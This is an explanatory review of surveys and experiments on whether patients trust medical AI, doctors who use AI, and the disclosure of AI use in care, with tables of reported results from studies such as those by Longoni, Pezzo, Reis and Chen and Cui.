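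Pew asked people who use chatbots for health information how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 29% would be extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. Some of the uncomfortable group have probably shared such information already, because asking a chatbot what is causing a cough means telling it about the cough. Respondents may have been thinking of documents or identifying details. A survey that relies on the phrase "personal information" doesn't show which meaning they had in mind.

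### The demand for a say

Patients who choose a chatbot know they are using one, but they have less control when a doctor or hospital uses AI on their behalf. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 53% of adults in Pew's June survey felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care. Asked to choose between two statements, 63% said they would like more say, 21% said they were comfortable with the say they had, and the rest were not sure.

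These answers show that many people want control, but not how strongly they want it. Neither statement mentioned a longer wait or a higher bill, so respondents could ask for more say without giving anything up. Many were also judging something they had never knowingly encountered. Only 16% said that a provider had used AI in their care, while 46% did not know. It is also unclear how much control would satisfy them. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people were satisfied with very little control.

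In the same survey, 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI. About eight in ten wanted to know if AI was making a diagnosis, analysing a scan or explaining lab results, compared with 64% for ordering prescription refills and 56% for scheduling an appointment.

People also want a human to check the machine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 78% of adults were open to AI translating for a patient, but only 26% were open to this without human review. Just 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions. Upper-income adults were more open to AI for prescription refills than lower-income adults (86% compared with 59%), so a service like Utah's may appeal least to people who have the most trouble paying for a doctor.

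The same Pew report found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their own care, for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a November 2026 Gallup poll in which over half of Americans, more than clinicians assume, were comfortable with AI making such decisions if a clinician could review and override the AI. Pew's result carries no such condition, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of a national survey, found that only about a quarter of respondents were comfortable with providers using AI. Nearly a third were neutral, so small changes in wording could shift many answers.

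A promise of human oversight evidently reassures people, but it is less clear what they think oversight means. Many would presumably not count a physician's name on a Utah prescription renewal as oversight if no physician had seen the renewal.

### Does familiarity breed trust?

People who have used AI for their health trust it much more than people who have not. In KFF's poll, 69% of users trusted it, compared with 18% of non-users. Handler and colleagues found that 36.6% of users had a lot of trust in AI to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of non-users. Among people who get health information from chatbots, Pew Research Center found that 45% of frequent users called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of occasional users.

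Some researchers conclude that using AI builds trust in it. The psychologist Patrycja Sleboda, who co-led two national surveys, says that "even a little exposure to AI" can make people more trusting (Medical Economics, *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis*, 2026). Only 20.9% of the respondents had used ChatGPT, which suggests that the data were collected before 2025.

But people who already trust AI are more likely to try it, and this alone could produce the difference. Suppose 33 of 100 adults trust AI with health questions before any of them has used it. Then 20 of these 33 go on to use it, along with 9 of the other 67, and nobody's opinion changes.

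| | Use AI for health | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust it | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| Do not trust it | 9 | 58 | 67 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

In this example, 69% of users (20 of 29) and 18% of non-users (13 of 71) trust AI. These percentages match KFF's, even though using AI had no effect on anyone's trust. The invented rates of use are plausible too. In Pew's June survey, 60% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned, although using chatbots may have caused some of the excitement. People who got a bad answer may also have stopped using AI, leaving mostly satisfied people among the frequent users. Education could play a part as well, since Handler and colleagues found that college graduates were both more likely to have used AI for healthcare and more in favour of doctors getting second opinions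 from it.

Americans became less open to medical AI as chatbot use spread, which suggests that use does not raise trust by much. In August 2024, 33% of US adults told Pew that they had ever used a chatbot, and by June 2026, 51% said that they use one. The newer wording is if anything stricter, because it leaves out people who tried a chatbot and stopped. The share of people open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, according to a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre described in HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026).

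The pattern by age also fits the theory poorly. Adults under 30 are among the most likely to use chatbots for health, but the share of them who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, according to Yam and colleagues. Adults 65 and over, who use chatbots least, became more optimistic.

Use could still affect trust despite these trends, because something else may have lowered opinion at the same time. A doctor at Ohio State attributed the fall in its poll to the ordinary hype cycle of a new technology. Handler and colleagues acknowledge that a one-time survey cannot show whether trust or use came first. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they first used a medical chatbot, preferably assigning access at random.

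## Experiments that set a machine against a human doctor

In an experiment, unlike in a survey, researchers can randomly assign people to hear about either a machine or a doctor. If the two groups respond differently, the likely reason is the type of provider. Most of these studies are vignette experiments, in which people respond to a short description of a hypothetical situation.

In an early test, *Do patients trust computers?* (Promberger and Baron, 2006), participants imagined medical problems and decided whether to have an operation after receiving a recommendation from a physician or a computer program. They were more likely to follow the physician. They also said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they went against it. This difference was larger when the recommendation came from a physician, which partly explained their preference. In a second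 study, people were more eager to make the decision themselves when the advice came from a program.

So people wanted the physician partly to have someone to share responsibility with, and a more accurate program would not have given them that.

### Turning down an equally good machine

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) reported probably the best-known experiments on the subject in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, people could sign up for a stress assessment. Some were told that a doctor would carry it out and others that a computer would, and both providers had the same record of accuracy. The sign-up rate was 40% among people offered the doctor and 26% among those offered the computer. These people were making a real decision, which is rare in this research. Each person heard about only one provider, so the computer put some people off even without a doctor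 to compare it with.

The second study measured the price at which people would be indifferent between the two providers. People would pay more to switch from a machine to a comparable human than to switch the other way.

Longoni and colleagues attribute patients' resistance to medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is different about their case. For example, a patient whose migraines don't follow the textbook may expect a doctor to notice this and a program to treat her as an average case. The researchers found that people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more strongly. In another study, this worry statistically accounted for people's reluctance, but that is weaker evidence, because people who dislike a machine for some other reason may agree with this complaint when they see it on a questionnaire.

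The last three studies are more convincing because the researchers changed the situation to see whether the resistance would go away. It did when they described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision. People apparently think a machine built for the average case is adequate for other patients but not for themselves.

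A later study, *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* (Frank, Elbæk and colleagues, 2021), supports the theory less well. In April and May 2020, the researchers asked more than a thousand people in Denmark and France whether they would want a physician or an AI to diagnose them for COVID-19. Fewer than 10% chose the AI. But respondents were almost as worried that a physician would overlook what was unique about their condition as they were that an AI would. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average worry in Denmark was 0.52 for the AI and 0.47 for the physician, and in France the two were practically equal.

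People's worry that the AI would neglect their uniqueness did not significantly predict whether they chose it, but people who had this worry about physicians were more likely to choose the AI. This does not refute Longoni and colleagues, because the analysis controlled for trust in the AI, which would hide much of the effect of uniqueness neglect if it works by lowering trust. However, the result suggests that not all patients see human doctors as the ones who will treat them as individuals.

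### Would people refuse a better machine?

Longoni and colleagues' third study, run in three versions, led to a dispute. Participants compared provider X, always a human, with provider Y, which was another human for some participants and a computer for others. They rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher ratings favoured Y. Y was either as accurate as X, slightly more accurate or much more accurate. The researchers concluded that people resisted AI "even when the performance of AI providers was explicitly specified to be superior".

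In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined the published figures and found what looks like the opposite. These are the average ratings when Y was a computer that outperformed the human.

| Task | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Judging a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
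| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Every average is above 4, so people on the whole preferred the better computer to the worse human. Pezzo and Beckstead calculated that chance was unlikely to explain any of the six results, although the lowest was borderline. Relative accuracy had two to three times the effect of whether Y was a human or a computer.

The two teams agree about the numbers but make different comparisons. Longoni and colleagues compared the superior computer with an equally superior human and found that people favoured the human more strongly. Pezzo and Beckstead compared the superior computer with the inferior human offered as the alternative, and found that people favoured the computer. The second comparison is the relevant one for a patient choosing between her own doctor and a chatbot.

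Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never claimed that people always reject machines, though they granted that a few of their sentences could give that impression. They said their results had always shown compensatory decisions, in which being a machine counts against a provider but other merits can make up for it. In a noncompensatory decision, one feature determines the choice, so a patient who refuses machines refuses even an excellent one.

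As evidence, they cited their fourth study, in which people chose among three providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. On average, the type of provider mattered most, accuracy mattered almost as much, and price mattered far less. But this ranking depends on the ranges the researchers chose. Accuracy only varied between 81% and 87%, and it would surely have mattered more if it had varied between 60% and 95%. People also differed widely in how much they minded a machine, so a fair number probably didn't mind or even preferred it.

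Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, welcomed the clarification but doubted that the fourth study proved the point. Each participant saw only 7 of the 18 possible combinations, so the study could not directly compare a better machine with a worse human. They also noted that more than 25 articles had cited the 2019 paper, and to their knowledge none had mentioned that people resisted AI only when it was no more accurate than the human. A few had stated that people resist AI even when it is more accurate.

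Both sides accept that people prefer a human when the two providers perform equally well, and that a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh this preference. Both also regard uniqueness neglect as a promising explanation for the preference. This resistance adds to the advantage a machine must offer before patients will hand over control.

Longoni and colleagues describe people as less sensitive to performance when the provider is a machine. If so, higher accuracy should have raised the ratings of computers less than the ratings of humans. But in all three versions of the third study, accuracy and type of provider had no significant interaction, a result neither side makes much of. It looks more as if people rated computers lower by a fixed amount, whatever their accuracy.

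Accuracy can make up for that deduction only if patients believe the figures and think the figures apply to them. Pezzo and Beckstead point out that uniqueness neglect could undermine the second belief. The woman in Utah might accept that software makes fewer mistakes than doctors on average, and still want a doctor because she suspects she is an exception.

### Thinking one understands the doctor

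People may also prefer doctors because they overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found that participants resisted medical algorithms both because the algorithms seemed hard to understand and because participants wrongly believed they understood how human doctors make decisions.

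Few people could say which features a dermatologist looks for in a mole, how she weighs them, or what would change her mind. Yet most would say they know roughly how she judges it: she looks at it and knows from experience what is dangerous. Her reasoning is as hidden from the patient as the algorithm's, but it doesn't feel hidden because she is a person. The later experiment with robots that mix intravenous drugs fits this account.

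If this is right, explaining the algorithm addresses only one of the two sources of the gap. A hospital could also reduce the gap by showing patients how little they know about their doctors' reasoning, but it would probably not want to, and doing so would not help patients judge the machine.

### What persuades people to choose the machine

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, tested eight possible influences on patients' choices at once. In January and February 2021, they asked 2,675 US adults to imagine that their family doctor suspected either leukaemia, which can be fatal, or sleep apnoea, presented as a matter of comfort and lifestyle. The doctor offered a choice between Dr. Williams, a human specialist, and Med-X, a clinic where a nurse would draw blood and a machine would do all the analysis. Insurance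 would cover only one, and the patient would pay the same either way. The researchers added or changed other details at random.

In results weighted to represent the US population, 52.9% chose Dr. Williams and 47.1% chose the AI clinic. The researchers called this substantial resistance, but a split this close could also mean that people had little preference. The resistance is clearer among those whose doctor had told them that scientific studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. Hearing this raised the odds of choosing the AI by about 50%, but roughly half of this group still chose the human.

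The table applies the estimated effects to 100 people, assuming for illustration that 45 of them would choose the AI clinic without the extra detail.

| Extra detail in the story | Would choose the AI clinic | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is proven more accurate than specialists | 55 | Yes |
| A trained counsellor at the AI clinic will listen to the patient for 45 minutes | 51 | Yes |
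| The doctor recommends the AI clinic to all patients, and the nurse has found an appointment | 51 | Yes |
| The AI will tailor its advice using 36 measurements of the patient | 48 | No |
| The AI is free of racial bias | 47 | No |
| The AI is free of financial bias | 47 | No |
| The family doctor will explain the results and take them into account | 42 | No |

The severity of the illness made almost no difference either.

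Two of the successful details changed more than people's opinion of the machine. The counsellor who listens is a person, so that version restored some of the human contact missing from the AI clinic. The doctor's recommendation also made the AI clinic more convenient, since the nurse had already found an appointment there, while seeing Dr. Williams required a referral. The experiment can't show whether people were following their doctor's advice or choosing the more convenient option.

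These results fit poorly with uniqueness neglect as an explanation. In the 2019 experiments, resistance disappeared when researchers presented the AI as personalised or as support for a human doctor. In this larger study, neither a promise of tailored advice nor a promise that the family doctor would make the final judgment had a clear effect. But the second promise was a weak test because it applied to both clinics. It made both options more attractive and gave people no particular reason to pick the machine.

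Robertson and colleagues also found less enthusiasm for a superior machine than Pezzo and Beckstead did, perhaps because of how people learned that it was superior. Participants in the 2019 experiments saw the two accuracy rates next to each other. Robertson's participants heard only that the AI was more accurate, not by how much, and had to weigh this against a named specialist. Some may also have refused because of privacy, since the AI clinic would add their anonymized data to its system.

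### The same advice under different labels

Chatbots made it easy to run another kind of experiment, in which researchers show everyone the same medical advice and change only the name of its source. This tests the effect of the label separately from the quality of the advice.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two such studies with 2,280 participants in total. Participants read scenarios in which patients received advice from an AI, a human physician, or a physician working with AI. They rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, and were less willing to follow it. This was true even when a physician was also involved, whereas in 2019 a physician's involvement had removed the negative effect.

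*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg) repeated the exercise in July 2025 with 1,502 US adults. The advice came from a human nurse on a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained for healthcare, or ChatGPT. It covered eating eggs when one has high cholesterol, going to hospital with chest discomfort, and freezing one's eggs. For the first two topics, the average credibility rating was 3.53 out of 5 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Describing the AI as a healthcare specialist gave it no overall advantage.

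The researchers also varied whether the advice matched common sense. In the chest-pain story, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Counterintuitive advice reduced credibility about as much as the AI label did. It had a larger effect than the label on whether people thought the patient should follow the advice, and its effect was largest for chest pain. This is a concern for people who design symptom checkers, because the correct advice for a frightening symptom is sometimes to stay at home.

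Landrum and colleagues found that people discounted counterintuitive advice from human nurses too, with no sign that they discounted it more when it came from a machine. By contrast, in five studies that the American Marketing Association described in *Patients trust AI more when the news is bad*, people were less willing to follow an AI's recommendation than a human's when the diagnosis was good news, especially if they were anxious about their health. The results may differ because Landrum's participants were judging advice to a fictional patient, and a reassuring diagnosis such as reflux is easier to accept on someone else's behalf.

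Results with fictional patients raise a larger problem for uniqueness neglect as an explanation. In the 2019 experiments, resistance disappeared when the patient was someone else, yet Reis and colleagues and Landrum and colleagues both found a penalty for AI advice given to someone else. Some participants may have imagined themselves as the patient, but the penalty probably has other causes too.

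One possible explanation is that people expect AI to be less accurate. Reis and colleagues describe their result as an "anti-AI bias", but a reader who can't check medical advice has good reason to consider its source. If she believes that chatbots make more mistakes than physicians, she should trust the same advice less when it comes from a chatbot. Her belief may be out of date, but evidence about AI's accuracy could correct it. Longoni and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in several experiments by telling participants that the human and AI providers were equally accurate.

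Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied both who wrote the health answers and how they were labelled. They took professionals' answers to 75 health questions from a collection and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. In an online survey, 142 people read some of these answers, with labels that were sometimes false, and rated their trust from 1 to 5.

| Who wrote the answer | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
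|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

People trusted GPT-4's answers slightly more than the professionals', but trusted any answer less if it had an AI label. The label had the bigger effect, so a correctly labelled GPT-4 answer still scored lower than a correctly labelled human one. Participants said AI explained things in simpler words and with a clearer structure. The human answers were reference material, though, and a doctor writing to a particular patient might have done better. The participants were also young, with nine in ten under 35.

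Sun and colleagues then brought 40 people into a laboratory and recorded their eye movements, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature as they read. Eye movements and pupil size varied with both the real author and the label, and heart-rate variability and skin temperature varied with the label. A computer model using these signals could tell high trust from low trust 73% of the time. So the label seems to affect how people read an answer, as well as how they fill in a questionnaire afterwards. But none of these signals measures trust itself, since pupils, for example, also widen when a text is hard to follow.

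### Has the penalty for AI shrunk?

The experiments don't show that people mind the AI label less now that so many of them use chatbots. The table gives the human's advantage in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, so that results on different scales are roughly comparable. All the figures except the competence rating are approximate conversions of published results.

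| Experiment | What people decided or rated | Human's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, published 2019 | Whether to sign up for a stress assessment | 0.35 |
| Landrum and colleagues, July 2025 | Whether the patient should take the advice | 0.25 |
| Landrum and colleagues, July 2025 | How credible the advice was | 0.35 |
| Landrum and colleagues, July 2025 | How competent the source was | 0.58 |
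| Sun and colleagues, published 2025 | How much they trusted the answer | 0.5 |

Landrum and colleagues' three results comparing the human nurse with the AI nurse differ more from one another than from the 2019 result. A researcher who compared the 2019 sign-ups with the first of the three would conclude that the penalty had shrunk, but one who used the competence rating instead would conclude that it had grown.

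Differences in design also make the studies harder to compare. People in the 2019 sign-up study were deciding about their own care and knew how accurate the provider was, while the 2025 participants rated written advice without knowing how accurate its source was. Landrum and colleagues also removed anyone who could not correctly identify the source of the advice. This was sensible for testing the label, but it probably made the penalty larger than it would be on a real website, where some people never notice who wrote the text. The gap between the 2020 study, in which fewer than 10% chose the AI, and the 2021 study, in which 47% did, is equally hard to interpret. Frank and colleagues gave a bare choice during the first wave of a pandemic, whereas many of Robertson's participants had read several points in the AI's favour.

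Comparing people within a single study avoids some of these problems. Landrum and colleagues asked participants how much experience they had with tools such as ChatGPT. If familiarity reduces the penalty, experienced users should rate the human nurse and the AI more similarly. Experienced users rated the AI sources as more competent than other participants did, but they also rated the human nurse higher. The gap was slightly smaller among experienced users, but this could easily have been chance.

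People's opinion of doctors had a clearer effect. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed, for example, that they understood their health better than most doctors do. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less trustworthy. In Denmark and France, people who trusted physicians less were more likely to choose the AI. So if the gap narrows in future, it could be because people think less of doctors, even if they think no better of machines.

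## Experiments on doctors who use AI

Patients in a clinic more often see a doctor who uses a machine than have to choose between the two. A doctor's presence might reassure people who would refuse the machine alone, but the machine might lower their opinion of the doctor.

Researchers noticed the second effect long before ChatGPT. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked students to imagine that they might have a broken ankle or a blood clot. The students thought less of a doctor who used a computer to help with the diagnosis. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, found that people rated a doctor who consulted a specialist about as highly as one who decided unaided, and gave lower ratings only to the doctor who consulted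 a computer.

Hospital patients seemed less bothered by doctors using AI. In April 2019, Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues gave 398 current and former patients of a Dutch hospital a story about a doctor who chose a treatment with or without AI support (*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, 2024). Overall, AI support made no significant difference to trust. Women rated the doctor with AI as less competent and less honest when the patient was a baby in intensive care, but the researchers compared several subgroups, so this could be due to chance. The participants had volunteered for the hospital's research panel and may have been more trusting than most patients.

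### What a mention of AI costs a doctor

More recent experiments have found a larger loss of trust. For *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (2025), Chen and Cui introduced 1,762 US adults in June 2024 to "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise in treating their imagined illness. Only the description of the doctor's use of "AI, such as ChatGPT" varied.

| What the profile said about AI | Intention to seek help from Doctor M (0 to 1) |
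|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| The doctor does not use it at all | 0.63 |
| The doctor uses it moderately | 0.34 |
| The doctor uses it extensively | 0.30 |

Trust also fell, slightly more for Doctor M as a professional than as a person. Chen and Cui's main estimate compares the first two rows combined with the last two, a gap of about 0.25. But most real doctors say nothing about AI, and compared with silence, the loss is about 0.18. The rest of the gap arises because Doctor M was rated higher after denying the use of AI. Some readers may have suspected that a doctor who didn't mention AI used it. Or the denial may have made AI seem like something to avoid, as a "no artificial colours" label does for colourings.

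Chen and Cui expected Republicans to mind AI more than other people would, but the loss was similar across parties, ages, genders and levels of education. It was smaller among people who often used AI themselves.

The mention of ChatGPT probably made matters worse, because it is a general chatbot and a patient in 2024 had some reason to wonder about a doctor who relied on it extensively. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) described the AI by its purpose instead. In January 2025, the researchers showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors and asked for ratings from 1 to 5.

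| What the advertisement said | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

All three kinds of AI significantly lowered every rating, and their effects did not differ significantly. The effects were fairly small. Willingness to book fell by 0.28 standard deviations for administrative AI and by about 0.4 for the other two, whereas the drop in Chen and Cui's experiment, compared with silence, works out at roughly 0.7.

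The result for administration is surprising, because software that handles paperwork shouldn't affect a diagnosis and might give the doctor more time with patients. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may worry about less contact with the doctor, data protection or rising costs, but didn't test these explanations. People may also find it odd for a doctor to advertise how she does her paperwork.

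### What the software does, and when the doctor looks at it

In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) gave participants in Germany more detail about how the doctor used AI. Participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor, from a routine check to an emergency. In some versions, the doctor examined images of the retina unaided. In others, software highlighted features in the images (descriptive support) or also suggested a preliminary diagnosis (diagnostic support). The doctor always made the final diagnosis.

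In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the decision was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Many participants wrote that they feared doctors would rely too much on the software. To prevent this, some suggested that the doctor should reach a diagnosis before seeing the machine's. The researchers tested this suggestion in a second experiment with 570 people.

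| What the software did | When the doctor looked at it | Trust in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No software | – | 5.17 |
| Highlighted features | Together with the images | 5.51 |
| Highlighted features | After making her own assessment | 5.54 |
| Suggested a diagnosis | Together with the images | 4.87 |
| Suggested a diagnosis | After making her own assessment | 5.35 |

People trusted the decision significantly less than an unaided doctor's only when the doctor saw the suggested diagnosis together with the images. Highlighting raised trust above the level for the unaided doctor. These differences may help explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether a doctor's involvement removes the penalty for AI. It did not remove the penalty in the labelling experiment by Reis and colleagues, but participants learned only that a human and an AI had both contributed, so they could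 easily have imagined a doctor copying the AI's answer.

The participants were about 25 years old on average, and two of the four stories concerned diseases that are more common in older people. Their willingness to follow the advice changed less than their trust did, possibly because every story ended with a worrying result that needed treatment. Clinics could still act on the finding by having doctors study the images alone first, but this will take longer, and saving time is a major reason for buying the software.

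A machine can improve people's opinion of the human who works with it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician's average rating for expertise was 5.71 when an AI monitored the whole scan automatically, compared with 4.61 without AI. When the technician had to ask the AI for a check, the rating was 4.99, which was not significantly higher than without AI. People may see automatic monitoring as a sensible precaution and a request for help as a sign of uncertainty.

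But the technician without AI stopped twice to consult a reference book, which probably made him look less expert, and the AI never made a mistake. Some participants saw the technician make errors and correct them. They rated him lower for this even if the scan eventually succeeded, while their trust in the AI hardly changed.

### When the doctor and the machine disagree

Schaffernak and colleagues never told participants whether the software agreed with the doctor. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher varied this in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*. In spring 2024, they asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. The radiologist recommended either another scan in six months or more tests immediately, and in most versions an AI also recommended one of these options.

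| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Would follow the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | No AI | 4.57 | 63% |
| Wait | Wait | 4.55 | 63% |
| Test now | Wait | 4.63 | 64% |
| Wait | Test now | 4.01 | 48% |

People were no more likely to follow the radiologist's advice when the AI agreed with it, and they were less likely to follow it only when the AI was more cautious. When the radiologist advised waiting, 37% of people wanted tests immediately if no AI was involved, and 52% did if an AI recommended tests. When the radiologist recommended tests, the AI's reassurance made no difference. People seem to have followed whichever of the two took the possible cancer more seriously, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine.

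Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, similarly found that people were more satisfied with a doctor who followed a computer's recommendation to order a test to rule out a serious disease. All the doctors in this experiment used the computer, so it doesn't show whether patients think less of a doctor for using one. Both results suggest that doctors may feel pressure to order unnecessary tests, because a doctor who correctly dismisses a false alarm can lose patients' confidence.

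*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Penn State, had 135 US adults talk to a simulated doctor instead of reading about one. Each had an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", an AI chatbot playing the part of a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

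When CareBot agreed, people found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they felt less certain about the medical question, and this uncertainty was associated with lower trust in Dr. Alex. Both effects appeared only among people who thought Dr. Alex seemed human-like. Participants rated the human-likeness of Dr. Alex, not CareBot, so the study does not show that people give more weight to a second opinion from a human-like machine. Perhaps people who found Dr. Alex robotic felt that they were watching two programs interact, and so had no trust in a doctor to lose. However, the study did not control how human-like Dr. Alex seemed to each person, so those who found Dr. Alex robotic may have differed from the others in other ways too.

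According to the paper's abstract, agreement between the AI and the doctor made the advice more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier. Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, instead links the impression of laziness to disagreement. The abstract is probably more accurate, since a doctor who asks a machine and then repeats its answer could well seem to be avoiding the work.

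Many patients now come to appointments with a second opinion from a chatbot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that patients whose chatbot agreed with their doctor tended to trust the doctor more, though people who already trust their doctor may be quicker to see agreement. Those who noticed a disagreement rarely sided with the chatbot, and mostly asked for an explanation or saw another doctor. However, in a field experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), some patients used a chatbot before their appointment, and both they and their doctors reported that these patients were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

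### Why surveys seem to show the opposite

In surveys, people often welcome AI as long as a doctor is involved. Chen and Cui cite an older survey in which 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening, but only 41% AI alone. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, a 2026 survey, 48% favoured using AI to check doctors' judgment and 20% opposed it.

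These survey answers don't contradict the experiments, because the two make different comparisons. The surveys mostly measure whether people find AI with a doctor acceptable, or better than AI alone. The experiments by Chen and Cui and by Reis and colleagues compare a doctor who uses AI with one who doesn't mention it. In May 2020, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared a doctor alone, a doctor with AI, and AI alone in one experiment. The table gives average scores out of 25 for short-lived and chronic illnesses combined.

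| | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Doctor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 16.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |
| Intention to use | 16.2 | 17.0 | 19.3 |

People appear to want a doctor involved when a survey compares AI alone with a doctor using AI (the first two columns), but AI appears to put patients off when an experiment compares a doctor using AI with a doctor alone (the last two). The three options ranked in the same order for both kinds of illness, although many of the individual differences were too small to rule out chance. The clear differences in trust were between AI alone for a chronic illness and a doctor alone for either kind of illness.

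Involving a doctor didn't relieve all of patients' worries about AI. Concern about legal responsibility averaged 21.4 out of 30 for a doctor with AI, about the same as for AI alone (21.0) and higher than for a doctor alone (18.4). When care involves both a doctor and AI, patients may wonder who would be held responsible for a mistake.

The experiments also use doctors whom participants have never met. In the focus groups in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their own doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Some would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new tools. People can't always predict their own reactions, but they know a lot about a doctor they have seen for years, so AI use would be one detail among many, whereas Doctor M's short profile mentioned little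 else. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate the loss for an established family doctor, and are a better guide to how people choose a new doctor from a website.

### What to tell patients

Pew found that most Americans want their doctors to disclose their use of AI, but a doctor who does so may lose patients' trust. One doctor interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) did not want to tell patients, because doing so might advertise that "I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". Doctors quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, however, considered openness essential to trust.

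The problem also occurs outside medicine. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed using AI were trusted less, mainly because using it seemed less legitimate.

In Chen and Cui's experiment, a doctor who admitted to using AI did worse than one who said nothing, and one who denied using it did best. Honesty therefore puts doctors at a disadvantage when each decides alone whether to disclose. Patients who avoid those who disclose may end up with doctors who use AI and don't say so. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a November 2026 commentary, argues that disclosure should be "policy, not etiquette". The experiment supports this argument, because if every doctor had to disclose, none would lose patients to colleagues who said nothing.

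Such a policy would also have to specify what doctors say. A patient told only that "this practice uses AI" can't tell whether her care will be better or worse. Judging by Schaffernak and colleagues' results, she would be more reassured to hear that the doctor read the scan first and then used the software as a check. But a clinic could say this whether or not its doctors work that way, and the patient couldn't check. To decide how much trust is warranted, she would need to know whether doctors make fewer mistakes with the software than without it. Doctor M's profile and the advertisements didn't include this information, so the lower ratings don't necessarily reflect prejudice against AI.

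Disagreements between a doctor and an AI are harder to disclose. The Penn State study's first author suggests that a doctor could say that one of her tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring. This would probably protect the patient's trust, but it doesn't tell them that the tool is an AI or that its advice differs from the doctor's. Asking another doctor would be more open. Binelli, Macis and Sartori (2026), in *Patients' Perceptions of AI Use in Health Care*, registered a plan to test how 2,000 people respond when a doctor who disagrees with an AI either keeps to her own advice or consults a colleague, who supports the AI's advice.

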